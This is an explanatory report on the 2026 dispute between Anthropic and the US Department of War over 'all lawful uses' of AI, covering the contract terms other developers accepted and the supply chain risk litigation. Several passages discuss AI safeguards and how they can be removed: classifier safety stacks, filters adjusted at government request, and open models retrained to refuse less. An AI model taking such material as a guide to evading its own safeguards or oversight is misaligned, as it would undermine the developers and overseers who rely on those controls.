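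The written exception would not have satisfied the department anyway. "You can't lead tactical ops by exception," a Pentagon official told Albergotti, and a list of exceptions indeed cannot anticipate every emergency. Michael went further, writing in an email that there was "no distinction in our world between weapons that are defensive or offensive". The department's own Directive 3000.09 makes such a distinction by exempting some human-supervised defensive systems from senior review. But misclassifying a weapon under the directive affects whether it gets that review, whereas under Anthropic's contract it could lead to the department losing the use of the model.

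### The January emails and the raid on Caracas

Weeks of silence followed, according to The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026). In January Michael wrote that he was "hoping that we are closer to engaging with your revised POV". Amodei repeated his two limits.

On January 15, three days after Hegseth's speech, Amodei sent a detailed explanation of his proposed guardrails. He wrote "with tremendous respect and deference" for the department's expertise and said he was not second-guessing how it ran its operations. He also offered more than once to help the department move to another supplier if it decided Anthropic was the wrong one.

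Michael bluntly called the guardrails "just not workable" and offered "one more chance to align on core principles". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California nonetheless described the private negotiations as consistently respectful.

The US capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, in early January added to the tension. Anthropic was working with Palantir, a data company whose software the military uses. An Anthropic employee asked Palantir what part Claude had played in the raid, and a senior Palantir executive, alarmed because the question seemed to imply disapproval, told the Pentagon. Anthropic denied expressing concern. By February 21, the episode had put the company's $200 million contract in doubt, according to *Trump team livid about Dario Amodei’s principled stand* (Gioino, 2026).

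The raid was prominent in Michael's account of the break. According to Fortune (2026), he told the All-In podcast in March that the department's reliance on Anthropic's AI had come as a shock and had eventually led to the split. He also complained in a court declaration that an unnamed Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in an operation, apparently this one. The court could not tell from the record whether the executive was worried about Claude's competence, the morality of the operation or its legality. Michael did not identify any step Anthropic took to stop the use, and the government did not dispute that Amodei had told the department before the break that the company had no objection.

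The raid may explain why the department became more worried in January, but it cannot explain the demand for "all lawful uses", which the department had made the previous autumn. Michael's concern about dependence is reasonable whatever the supplier's terms, since a military that relies on a single model for its most sensitive work should want a second one.

The Next Web, citing the Guardian and ProPublica, also reported that Michael held stock in xAI, one of Anthropic's rivals. xAI stood to gain if Anthropic lost its place with the department, so the holding is a conflict of interest. It does not show that Michael acted for private gain, and the department was asking xAI to accept the same clause.

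### What the public knew

Albergotti wrote on January 16 that tension between Anthropic and the military had been building "in recent weeks". An administration official told him that the company's wish to control specific military uses went too far.

On January 29, Reuters' *Pentagon clashes with Anthropic over military AI use, sources say* (2026) cited six people who said the talks were at a standstill, while Anthropic called them "productive". Pentagon officials were arguing, in line with Hegseth's memo, that they could use commercial AI regardless of a company's usage policy as long as they obeyed US law. Some of the sources said the Pentagon would probably need Anthropic's staff to adapt the company's models, because they had been trained to avoid harm.

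By the end of January, newspapers had reported the demand, the two subjects in dispute and the deadlock, but not yet the emails or the missile question.

Anthropic and officials also quarreled over matters outside the contract. Anthropic had opposed a bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI. In an essay that January, Amodei backed using AI for defense, except in ways that would make the country resemble its "autocratic adversaries". He also called the fatal shootings of US citizens protesting immigration enforcement in Minneapolis a "horror". Any of this could have made officials less willing to compromise, though none of it concerned how well Claude worked.

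In mid-February a senior administration official said the Pentagon was considering cutting Anthropic off, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). The department was also pressing OpenAI, Google and xAI for the same terms. In the view of one anonymous source Axios quoted a day later, senior defense officials had long been frustrated with Anthropic and had "embraced the opportunity to pick a public fight".

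Late on February 15, Amodei was still trying to clear things up in private, and emailed Michael that some of Anthropic's intent "may have gotten lost in the back and forth on legal language". *Anthropic and Dario Amodei* (Internal Tech Emails, 2026) reproduces the opening of that email. Both men complained in their emails about "noise" in the press, and each had reason to, since Amodei had published his essay and given the New York Times an interview on February 12, and administration officials were briefing reporters anonymously.

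### The meeting of February 24

Amodei met Hegseth in Washington on Tuesday, February 24. The court relied on a description of the meeting by Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, which the government did not dispute. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He did not say that the models were unsafe or compromised. He ended with an ultimatum that Anthropic accept "all lawful uses" by 5 p.m. on Friday, February 27.

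Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, the department would immediately designate it a supply chain risk and keep it from working with the department, its partners or any other federal agency. Or the department might invoke the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

Contemporary reports differed. Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026) quoted a senior defense official who called the meeting "not warm and fuzzy at all", but cited another source who said it was cordial and nobody raised their voice. One person close to the discussion told Michigan Public (2026) that Hegseth had raised the possibility of canceling the $200 million contract. A Pentagon official instead spoke of compelling the company and blacklisting it. Albergotti reported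 a senior official's statement that Hegseth would use the Defense Production Act and the supply chain label together.

Amodei called the two threats "inherently contradictory", because one treated Anthropic as a security risk and the other treated Claude as essential to security. The threats were consistent as alternatives in a negotiation, since Hegseth could carry out one without the other. But the claims behind them are hard to believe together, because a government that feared sabotage by Anthropic would not want to force Claude into its own systems.

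Other evidence from that week fits the second threat better. Claude was then the only model in use for the military's most sensitive work, and a defense official told Axios before the meeting that "we need them and we need them now". But Hegseth told Amodei the same day that he had many other vendors. Albergotti's official said xAI had already agreed to classified use of Grok and other companies were close to similar agreements, so Hegseth may have meant vendors he expected to have soon.

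It is unclear how much compulsion would have achieved. The limits on Claude Gov were contractual, so an order overriding the contract would have lifted them without any engineering. But if the model itself refused a task, the department would have needed Anthropic to train another one. Albergotti thought the Pentagon would probably use the act and that Anthropic could then comply while saving face. He also thought the company might sue over whether the act applied to software.

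### Anthropic's refusal

On February 26 Amodei said that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. He accepted that the department could choose its contractors and promised an orderly handover if it chose someone else, but he strongly preferred to keep supplying Claude with the two safeguards in place.

He added that, to Anthropic's knowledge, the two limits had not slowed the military's adoption of its models. That is a good argument that the limits had done little harm so far, but a weaker one that they would do little harm later, because the department wanted freedom to use AI in ways it had not tried yet.

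He also objected to the department's proposed standard, telling Michael that a promise to obey the law would not rule out domestic surveillance because US law permits some of it. He wrote that the department's draft language seemed to "completely remove our redlines".

The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, had restated its position before Amodei's announcement, writing that it would not "let ANY company dictate the terms regarding how we make operational decisions" and that access for all lawful purposes would keep Anthropic from "jeopardizing critical military operations". According to Fortune (2026), he did not explain what those purposes included. Amodei did not dispute that military decisions were the department's to make.

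By Friday the argument had become personal. Fortune (2026) reported that the Pentagon had called Amodei a liar with a "God complex". It also reported that Anthropic enforced its two limits through safeguards built into Claude as well as through its contracts, which was not true of Claude Gov. Readers in February could easily have imagined a model shutting down in mid-battle, which made the department's complaint sound more urgent than the facts about Claude Gov supported.

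### The posts of February 27

At 3:47 p.m., more than an hour before the deadline, Trump posted on Truth Social, his social network, that the country would never let a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" dictate how its military fights. He accused Anthropic of trying to "STRONG-ARM" the department into obeying its terms of service "instead of our Constitution", and of putting American lives at risk.

President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, though agencies such as the Department of War would have six months to phase it out. He also threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during that period. Amodei had publicly offered such help the day before.

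A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted on X that Anthropic had delivered "a master class in arrogance and betrayal". He wrote that the department must have "full, unrestricted access to Anthropic's models for every LAWFUL purpose". He accused the company of seeking a veto over military operations and directed the department to designate it a supply chain risk. No contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, that would stop an aircraft manufacturer that supplies the military from using Claude to answer customers' emails. Anthropic was to keep serving the department for up to six months while the department moved to "a better and more patriotic service". The formal designation followed on March 3.

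When Hegseth's post appeared, Michael was on the phone with Anthropic. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), he was suggesting that the company allow the analysis of some bulk data on Americans. If that is right, the purchased records that Amodei had written about the day before were part of the last obstacle to an agreement. The word "some" suggests that the department's negotiator was still discussing where to set a limit, although Hegseth wrote that the department's position "has never wavered and will never waver".

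On March 4, the day after the date on the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California concluded that the government had been negotiating with Anthropic in private while punishing it in public. The court interpreted "strong-arm", a term both Trump and Hegseth used, as a complaint about Anthropic's public pressure. The government maintained that it was responding to Anthropic's refusal of its terms, not to the company's speech. In September, a federal appeals court in Washington denied Anthropic's petitions in the parallel case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

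### From "woke" models to a "woke" company

Trump's July 2025 order against "woke AI" concerned the output of models, such as pictures of popes and Vikings, while his February 2026 post concerned Anthropic's terms of service. Neither he nor Hegseth gave an example of a false or slanted answer from Claude. Hegseth wrote of "corporate virtue-signaling" and "Silicon Valley ideology" in his post, though he did not use the word "woke". He also mocked Anthropic for its links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long worried about the dangers of AI.

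Before the ultimatum, David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, had called Amodei "woke" and accused him of fear-mongering after Amodei criticized the administration's attempts to curb AI regulation, according to Futurism. That dispute was about state laws, not weapons or the accuracy of Claude's answers. Officials were thus already using the word for a political opponent as well as for AI models, and Hegseth's January phrase about "ideological constraints" made it easy to apply to a usage policy.

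Michael connected the two meanings on the podcast in March. Semafor quoted him as saying that Claude might have a "policy bias based on their constitution, their culture, their people". The constitution is Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Michael said he did not want Lockheed Martin using such a model to design weapons for him, but he did not object to Boeing using it for commercial jets. His position was much narrower than Hegseth's ban on "any commercial activity".

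Michael has a point, since developers do shape their models' values and Anthropic does so openly. But testers can check whether those values distort Claude's work. The published tests of Claude's commercial versions gave no reason to single Claude out, and Michael cited no tests of Claude Gov.

The two restrictions also have little to do with what Trump's order calls "woke". They do not concern race, sex or historical accuracy, and Amodei noted that the government's purchases of Americans' data had drawn opposition from both parties in Congress.

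### Whether January foreshadowed the dispute

When Hegseth spoke on January 12 about models that "won't allow you to fight wars", the department's dispute with Anthropic was already under way, though the public did not know about it. The department had been asking Anthropic for "all lawful uses" for at least several weeks, and for about four months if Anthropic's date is right. Amodei and Michael had already argued about missiles. The chronology therefore does not support reading Hegseth's line, in hindsight, as a warning of what happened in February.

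It is not certain that Hegseth had Anthropic in mind. The court noted that news coverage in the government's own record quoted the line "in reference to" the department's talks with Anthropic, but the court was describing press reports and made no finding about what Hegseth was thinking. Albergotti's article of January 16 had relied on one anonymous person for the connection. Semafor later wrote that Hegseth had "hit back" at Anthropic in the speech, citing its own earlier reporting. The Associated Press report on PBS recalled the speech in its coverage of the ultimatum, but that does not show the reporter had separate evidence of what Hegseth meant. Still, the timing makes the anonymous source believable.

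The memo covered every supplier, not only Anthropic, and the department was pressing four developers for the same terms. The difficult talks with Anthropic may have led Hegseth to make the clause a general rule, but no public document shows this.

The memo changed the negotiation. In the autumn, Michael could in principle have traded away the "all lawful uses" condition. After January 9, it was the secretary's written order, with a July deadline for putting it into contracts. A deal that kept Anthropic's two bans would have needed an exception. By the end of January, officials were arguing from the same position.

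A close reader of the memo could have predicted in January that Anthropic would lose its Pentagon work if it kept its limits. The punishment was harder to foresee, because Hegseth mentioned neither a supply chain designation nor the Defense Production Act in the memo or the speech. The court found no discussion in the record of Anthropic as a possible supply chain risk until after the talks had become public.

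## The terms other AI developers accepted

xAI had signed an agreement to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks by February 23, 2026. OpenAI reached one on February 27, the day Trump and Hegseth cut Anthropic off, and Google followed in late April. All three accepted some version of "any lawful use", but they kept different amounts of control over what the military could do with their models.

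The Pentagon grades its networks by "Impact Level", with level 5 covering sensitive but unclassified information, including the work on GenAI.mil. Level 6 covers secret information, and level 7 is a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). The clause matters most on levels 6 and 7. One source in Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) said that people on unclassified systems mostly want help with their PowerPoint slides.

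| Developer | Date of classified agreement | Wording on lawful use | Limits known to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI (now part of SpaceX) | By February 23 | "all lawful use" | None |
| OpenAI | February 27, with an amendment announced March 2 | "all lawful purposes" | Clauses on weapons, surveillance and high-stakes decisions; safety software that OpenAI runs; cloud use only |
| Google | Late April | "any lawful government purpose" | A statement that some uses "should not" happen |
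| Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Oracle, Reflection | May 1 | "lawful operational use" | None |

On May 1 the department announced agreements with all eight companies for levels 6 and 7.

### xAI

xAI gave the Pentagon what it wanted first and with the least fuss. By February 19 it had told officials that it was "ok with 'all lawful use' at any classification level", according to Axios' sources. A defense official confirmed the signed agreement four days later, in Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026), on the eve of Hegseth's meeting with Amodei. xAI did not respond to requests for comment, and the reports of the deal mention no limits beyond the law.

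xAI's acceptance of the clause did not guarantee that Grok would comply with an officer's request. The commercial version of Grok 4 refused 45 percent of the Army veterans' questions in FitzGerald and colleagues' tests, so xAI probably had to supply a more compliant version for the permission to be of much use. Axios reported that xAI, OpenAI and Google had already lifted their "ordinary safeguards" for unclassified military work, but did not specify whether these safeguards were contract terms, monitoring software or trained refusals.

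### What OpenAI's contract forbids

On February 23 a source told Axios that OpenAI and the Pentagon were "not close to getting a deal", but they reached one four days later. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published on February 28, says the company wanted to "de-escalate things" between the department and American AI developers. OpenAI had asked the department to offer every developer the same terms and told the government that it opposed labeling Anthropic a supply chain risk.

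OpenAI listed three red lines for the use of its technology: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as a "social credit" system. Anthropic had insisted on versions of the first two. OpenAI also published the relevant part of the contract, so readers can compare the red lines with what the department signed.

The contract lets the department use the model "for all lawful purposes". It bars using the model to "independently direct autonomous weapons" only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Directive 3000.09 allows autonomous weapons that pass a senior review, so the department could approve such a weapon and then argue that no policy required human control and the ban did not apply. The limit on high-stakes decisions likewise covers only decisions that already need a human's approval, so both clauses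 are much weaker than the red lines they are supposed to enforce.

The original language on surveillance was even weaker. It required intelligence work to comply with the Fourth Amendment, FISA, Executive Order 12333 and other existing rules, and prohibited "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information "as consistent with these authorities". An agency that bought phone locations from a data broker could say it was following those rules and that its monitoring was therefore constrained.

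OpenAI argued that the contract would still protect its red lines if the government changed the rules, because it refers to laws and policies "as they exist today". The published text supports this only in part. It cites Directive 3000.09 by date, January 25, 2023, but in a sentence about testing weapons before deployment. The clause on human control mentions "Department policy" without a date. The years in "National Security Act of 1947" and "Foreign Intelligence and Surveillance Act of 1978" are part of the laws' names, and Congress has amended both many times. OpenAI could make a good case that the 2023 testing requirement would still apply after the directive is rewritten, as Trump ordered in June. Its case for the rest would be weaker, unless unpublished parts of the contract are clearer.

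### Amodei's objection and the March amendment

Amodei had made the main objection to this kind of language on February 26, the day before OpenAI signed. He wrote that a promise to obey the law would not rule out domestic surveillance, because the law permits some of it. He was criticizing the drafts that the department had offered Anthropic. In its statement, OpenAI explained why his objections did not apply to its own deal.

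OpenAI answered that the department considered mass domestic surveillance illegal, had no plans for it, and had agreed to make this explicit in the contract. It also said that a model running in the cloud could not power autonomous weapons. It said it did not know why Anthropic could not reach the same deal.

The answer on surveillance did not match the text OpenAI had published with it, which contained no statement that mass surveillance was outside lawful use. On March 2, OpenAI announced additional language under which the model "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The department understands this to forbid "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of them, including with personal information bought from companies.

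The amendment is the only published clause in these agreements that clearly restricts the department more than existing law does. Agencies maintain that they may buy Americans' location records without a warrant, but the amended contract bars them from using OpenAI's model to track people with those records. OpenAI needed the amendment, which suggests that Amodei's objection was right about the first version.

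The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" do not rule out other uses. Asking the model which phones had been at a protest and where their owners slept would be deliberate tracking. But if an analyst searched a foreign militia's messages and the model also summarized what thousands of Americans had written to the militia, the department could call the result incidental. Each clause in the amendment also concerns the purpose of a search, which OpenAI would have to infer from the prompts.

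OpenAI added that the department had "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement. This promise may protect Americans' data more than the wording does, since those agencies have the most reason to analyze it. But the promise is not in the clauses OpenAI published, and a new agreement could end it.

According to the Philadelphia Inquirer, Michael was asking Anthropic on February 27 to allow the analysis of some bulk data on Americans. Three days later, OpenAI announced that the department had accepted a ban on tracking Americans with such data. The two positions are compatible if the department wanted to analyze the data without tracking particular people. Still, the department had agreed to a limit on one of the two subjects it was punishing Anthropic over.

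### OpenAI's safety layer

OpenAI relies less on its contract than on how it delivers the model. It keeps "full discretion" over what it calls its safety stack, which includes classifiers that check prompts and answers for forbidden uses. It says it can update the classifiers itself and use them to verify independently that nobody crosses its red lines. Engineers with security clearances help the government use the model, and cleared safety researchers are "in the loop", though OpenAI did not say whether the researchers see individual requests. It also promised not to supply a model without safety training.

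The model runs only in the cloud, not on "edge devices" such as a computer aboard a drone. OpenAI said that fully autonomous weapons would require edge deployment. That is true of a drone that must keep fighting after losing its radio link, but less convincing for one that stays connected, because a model in a data center could pick targets from the drone's pictures and send back instructions. Cloud deployment also doesn't stop the model from recommending targets to an officer, which the published clauses allow.

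OpenAI claimed that other developers had "reduced or removed" their guardrails and relied mostly on usage policies. That fairly describes Claude Gov. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that its usage limits were purely contractual. OpenAI accepted weaker written promises than Anthropic had wanted, but says it has more power to enforce them.

The department's choice of OpenAI is hard to reconcile with its complaint about Anthropic. Michael had warned that Anthropic might interfere with its model during combat, though the company had no technical means of doing so. OpenAI says it can run and update filters on a model that the military is using. A filter that blocked a lawful request during an operation would create the problem Hegseth described in January, a model that won't allow the military to fight.

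One explanation is that the department cared most about the principle of "all lawful purposes". OpenAI accepted it and presented its own limits as consistent with the law, whereas Anthropic wanted two exceptions. Another explanation is that the department expected OpenAI to adjust the filters when asked. Either way, the arrangement is hard to reconcile with Trump's June memorandum, under which no supplier should be able to disable a model.

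OpenAI said it could terminate the contract if the department broke it, adding, "We don't expect that to happen." Termination would stop future use, but OpenAI would first have to find out about the breach.

### Google's deal and the staff letter

The Information, a technology news site, revealed Google's agreement on April 28. Google has not published the contract, so its wording comes from that report. According to eWeek's *Google's New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over 'Irreparable Damage'*, the parties agreed that the model "should not be used" for two purposes, and that neither was what they intended it for. One is mass surveillance inside the United States, and the other is autonomous weapons, which includes choosing their targets. The clause ends with the qualification "without appropriate human oversight and control".

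Google's clause appears to cover more than OpenAI's, because it mentions choosing targets as well as directing weapons. But its "should not" expresses a wish, whereas OpenAI's contract uses "will not" and "shall not". It is also unclear whether the phrase about human oversight applies to surveillance. If it does, mass surveillance would be acceptable if someone supervised it. The contract gives Google no right to "control or veto" the government's lawful operational decisions.

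Google also agreed to help adjust its safety settings and filters at the government's request, giving up the control that OpenAI had made the center of its defense. For this reason, Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) called Google's contract more permissive than OpenAI's. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, wrote that Google "can't veto usage" and was relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". His description matches the contract's reported wording.

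More than 560 Google employees published a letter asking chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse classified work, and news of the deal broke hours later, according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*. The number of signatures later passed 600. A similar revolt in 2018 had helped drive Google out of Project Maven, which then used AI to analyze drone footage. The new letter came too late to have much chance, since The New York Times had reported in February that Google was "close" to a classified agreement.

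*Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest* (Miller, 2026) reported that Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, publicly defended the contract. In the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*, a spokesperson said Google was "proud" to support national security and listed logistics, cybersecurity, translation, fleet maintenance and infrastructure defense as examples of its work. The employees feared other uses, and the contract does not limit the department to the ones listed. The company also said it remained committed to the "consensus" that AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight.

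In February, Google left a $100 million Pentagon contest to build software for drone swarms after an internal ethics review, according to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon's classified AI deal*. OpenAI took part only to translate spoken commands into digital instructions and stayed out of drone control, weapon integration and target selection. xAI entered with no such reported restriction. Declining a project keeps a developer's own staff from building a weapon, but it cannot stop the department from designing one with the help of a general-purpose model it has already bought.

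### The agreements of May 1

The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* names eight companies, including Oracle, which joined a few hours after the first seven. In the announcement, the department promises to help troops make decisions "in complex operational environments" but gives no contract language. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the companies were still finalizing their contracts. The department did not disclose prices or when the models would be available.

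Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle mainly provide the computing that models run on. Oracle (2026) described its agreement as "for lawful use". A company that rents out servers concedes less by accepting this term than a developer with a list of forbidden uses does. The announcement does not cover cases where a cloud company has agreed to all lawful uses but the developer of a model on its servers has not.

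Michael told CNBC that the department had also signed up suppliers of open-source AI, which he called "a new effort". A customer with its own copy of an open model can usually retrain it to refuse less and run it without the developer's filters. If such a model is good enough, using it is the most complete way for a military to prevent suppliers from limiting its operations.

Warren (2026) pointed out in *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* that Reflection, an NVIDIA-backed startup, had not publicly released any model by July. Outsiders therefore could not check a Reflection model for truthfulness or political slant, the qualities Hegseth had said would decide which models the department used. The department may have tested an unreleased model.

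Warren asked Hegseth for the full contracts and for answers by July 20. She wanted to know whether all eight companies had the same terms, whether OpenAI's language had changed since February 28, and whether the department had offered anyone narrower terms that it had not offered Anthropic. The March amendment gives reason to ask the last question. Warren also cited a New York Times report that officials hoped the new deals would push Anthropic to drop its objections. In February, one official had acknowledged to Axios that the fight with Anthropic was also a useful way to set the tone for talks with its competitors.

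### How much the remaining limits would stop

Suppose a Pentagon intelligence agency buys a year of phone locations for an American city and wants to use a model to track the people who attended a protest. If the search is lawful, nothing known about xAI's agreement would prevent it. Under Google's contract, the model should not be used for mass surveillance, but Google could not veto the search and might have to adjust a filter that blocked it. OpenAI's contract forbids the search, and the agency would first need a new agreement. OpenAI's classifiers might also catch the attempt.

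The contracts matter less for drones that find and attack radars by themselves. xAI's reported terms would allow any lawful weapon. Google's clause depends on what counts as "appropriate" oversight, which the department would decide. OpenAI's clause would probably allow the drones once they had passed the department's review. OpenAI's choice not to install its model on them is the practical obstacle, and the company could reverse it.

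xAI appears to have given up any limits of its own on lawful use. Google kept a statement of its values but gave up the means of enforcing it. OpenAI mostly restated existing rules on weapons, obtained a real restriction on surveillance, and relied on software for the rest of its protection. It also retreated from its earlier position, since none of the clauses it published in 2026 repeats the ban on weapons work that its spokesperson cited in June 2025.

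Moving limits into software has a drawback for the public as well as for the military, because only OpenAI and the department know what the classifiers block on a secret network, whereas anyone can read and debate a published clause. One source told Axios in February that "the whole game" was building systems that are safe and checking afterwards how people used them. OpenAI is the only one of the three developers known to have reserved the means to do that.

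### GenAI.mil and the move away from Claude

The agreements gave the Pentagon more suppliers while GenAI.mil was gaining users. About 80,000 people in the department used generative AI when Trump's second term began, according to James Mazol, Michael's deputy. GenAI.mil passed one million users within two months of opening in December 2025, the department reported in *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*. It had 1.3 million by May 1 and 1.6 million by late June.

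On September 22, Mazol said that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used the platform, according to *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026). Two days later, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) attributed the figure in its title to the Pentagon's top AI officer. The number of users in one week cannot exceed the number who have ever used the platform, so either Mazol's figure was out of date or the two officials were counting different things. These are the latest public figures.

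Mazol estimates that about half a million people use the platform nearly every day. That figure is a better measure of the platform's value than the larger totals, which include some people who logged in because Hegseth had told the entire workforce to.

ChatGPT and Grok joined Gemini on August 31, almost seven months after the department announced OpenAI's partnership. Lopez wrote that users could now get "a first, second and third opinion". Mazol said the department would also spread such models across its secret and top secret networks. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, worried about the computing power this would take. "We don't have the capacity," he said. He wanted the department to choose models of the right size for each job.

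On September 10, Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved from Anthropic to the new suppliers and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. All of the work on Maven had moved months earlier. Michael said it had been a mistake to rely on a single model, whoever made it.

One official told Vincent that GenAI.mil offered no way to build agents or connect the models to an inbox, although the department had been advertising that its staff had deployed hundreds of thousands of agents there. The official paid for Claude at home and could do with it in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems.

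## The supply chain risk designation and the court rulings

Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on March 3, 2026, under two separate laws, and Anthropic challenged both designations on March 9. While the two cases were in court, the department was moving its classified work off Claude because of the designations. Anthropic won in a California district court in August and lost in a federal appeals court in Washington in September. Both rulings can stand because they concern different laws, although the judges also disagreed about the same facts.

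### Two laws with the same label

A supply chain risk is usually the danger that someone will tamper with a product on its way to the buyer, for example by hiding malicious code in a router. Two federal laws let the Pentagon exclude suppliers for this reason.

Section 3252 of Title 10, the part of the US Code on the armed forces, dates from 2010. Congress worried then that a global technology industry had left the department's networks open to attack, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Section 4713 of Title 41, on public contracts, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and the heads of other agencies can use it too. The appeals court's opinion, listed by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, sets out the terms of Section 4713.

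| | Section 3252 (2010) | Section 4713 (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Feared conduct | Sabotage, malicious functions, or acts that "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, malicious functions, extracting data, or acts that "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Technology covered | National security systems | Covered information technology products |
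| Findings required | Exclusion is necessary, and no less intrusive measure is reasonably available | The same |
| Notice to the supplier | The law requires none in advance | Required, with a chance to respond, but it can come afterward in urgent cases |
| Court | Federal district court | D.C. Circuit only |

Under either law, the department can exclude a company as a contractor and as a subcontractor. Neither law supports the ban on "any commercial activity" between Anthropic and the military's suppliers that Hegseth announced on February 27. Section 3252 also gives the secretary no power over what other agencies buy.

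The 2018 law is the reason for the second case. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that a company notified of an exclusion under that law has 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. No other court may review the exclusion. Challenges under Section 3252 do not have to go there, so Anthropic contested that designation in the California court, along with Trump's and Hegseth's posts. Notice & Comment, the blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, called the 2018 law "rarely used", so the appeals judges probably had few earlier cases to guide them.

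### Michael's four-page memo

Emil Michael, who had led the talks with Anthropic, also wrote the risk assessment of the company. His four-page memo is dated March 2, one business day after Hegseth publicly ordered the designation. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the memo contained the government's entire rationale. The file also included a contractor's background report on Anthropic from February 26, but the court found no evidence in it of the risks Michael described.

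Some of Michael's concerns were technical. He wrote that the department would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party". He said that AI models are "acutely vulnerable to manipulation" and that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior mid-operation if it thought someone had crossed its red lines. He also warned of "drift", meaning the model might get worse as Anthropic introduced new data.

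His other concerns were about Anthropic's conduct. In Michael's account, the company had started as a "potentially manageable" business problem and become an unacceptable threat for four reasons:

- It insisted on terms that restricted the department more than the law does.
- It asked for "an approval role in the operational decision chain".
- It used the negotiations for public relations and became "increasingly hostile" in the press.
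- Its leaders questioned the use of Claude during active military operations.

None of the four is a flaw in the software. The demand for an approval role would be the most serious, but the court found no evidence of it beyond the usage policy. The complaints about the press and the question concern Anthropic's statements, which later formed much of its free speech case.

Michael was an awkward choice to assess the risk because he had spent three months negotiating with the company. The department's own regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. Michael told the court that his office had taken over assessments of AI suppliers after a reorganization in 2025.

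### The injunction and the first appeals court order

Civilian agencies had started dropping Claude within hours of Trump's post. The Office of Personnel Management blocked it that day, and the next day the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to use it. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about being associated with it. The company estimated that the measures, if they lasted, would cost it between half and all of its defense-related revenue, and billions of dollars in 2026.

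On March 26 Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued a preliminary injunction, which blocked the section 3252 designation and both men's directives while the case continued. The injunction did not require the department to use Claude or prevent it from lawfully switching to other suppliers. The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit but did not ask for an emergency stay.

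The D.C. Circuit, however, refused on April 8 to suspend the section 4713 exclusion while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing how the department obtains vital AI during an active military conflict. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche called the order "a resounding victory for military readiness", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The order left one designation in force while the other was blocked, so the department could keep removing Claude from its systems.

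The same three judges heard the case on May 19. Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, both Trump appointees, asked whether a court could second-guess Hegseth at all. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that they also suggested AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of the supplier might justify the exclusion. The eventual ruling was consistent with their questions. Two days after the hearing, the judges asked for more briefs. In June, after Anthropic had received the department's decision on whether to reconsider, they joined the company's second petition to its first.

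### Lin's ruling for Anthropic

On August 27 Lin granted Anthropic summary judgment on most of its claims, finding no factual dispute that needed a trial. She held that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech, denied it due process and violated section 3252.

To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for that response. Lin found direct evidence of motive in the government's documents, including Hegseth's post and Michael's complaints about the press.

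The government replied that it would have assessed the same risk if Anthropic had refused the contract term in silence. Lin rejected this argument partly because the department had worked with Anthropic under the same two restrictions for two years without calling the company a supply chain risk.

She also relied on a filing in which the government expressed concern that Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever the contract said. She read this as conceding that accepting the department's terms would not have spared the company. That reasoning is less convincing, because Hegseth's ultimatum of February 24 clearly implied that it would. But the ultimatum also weakens the government's position, because if signing would have prevented the designation, Hegseth cannot have been very worried about secret tampering, which a contract does not stop.

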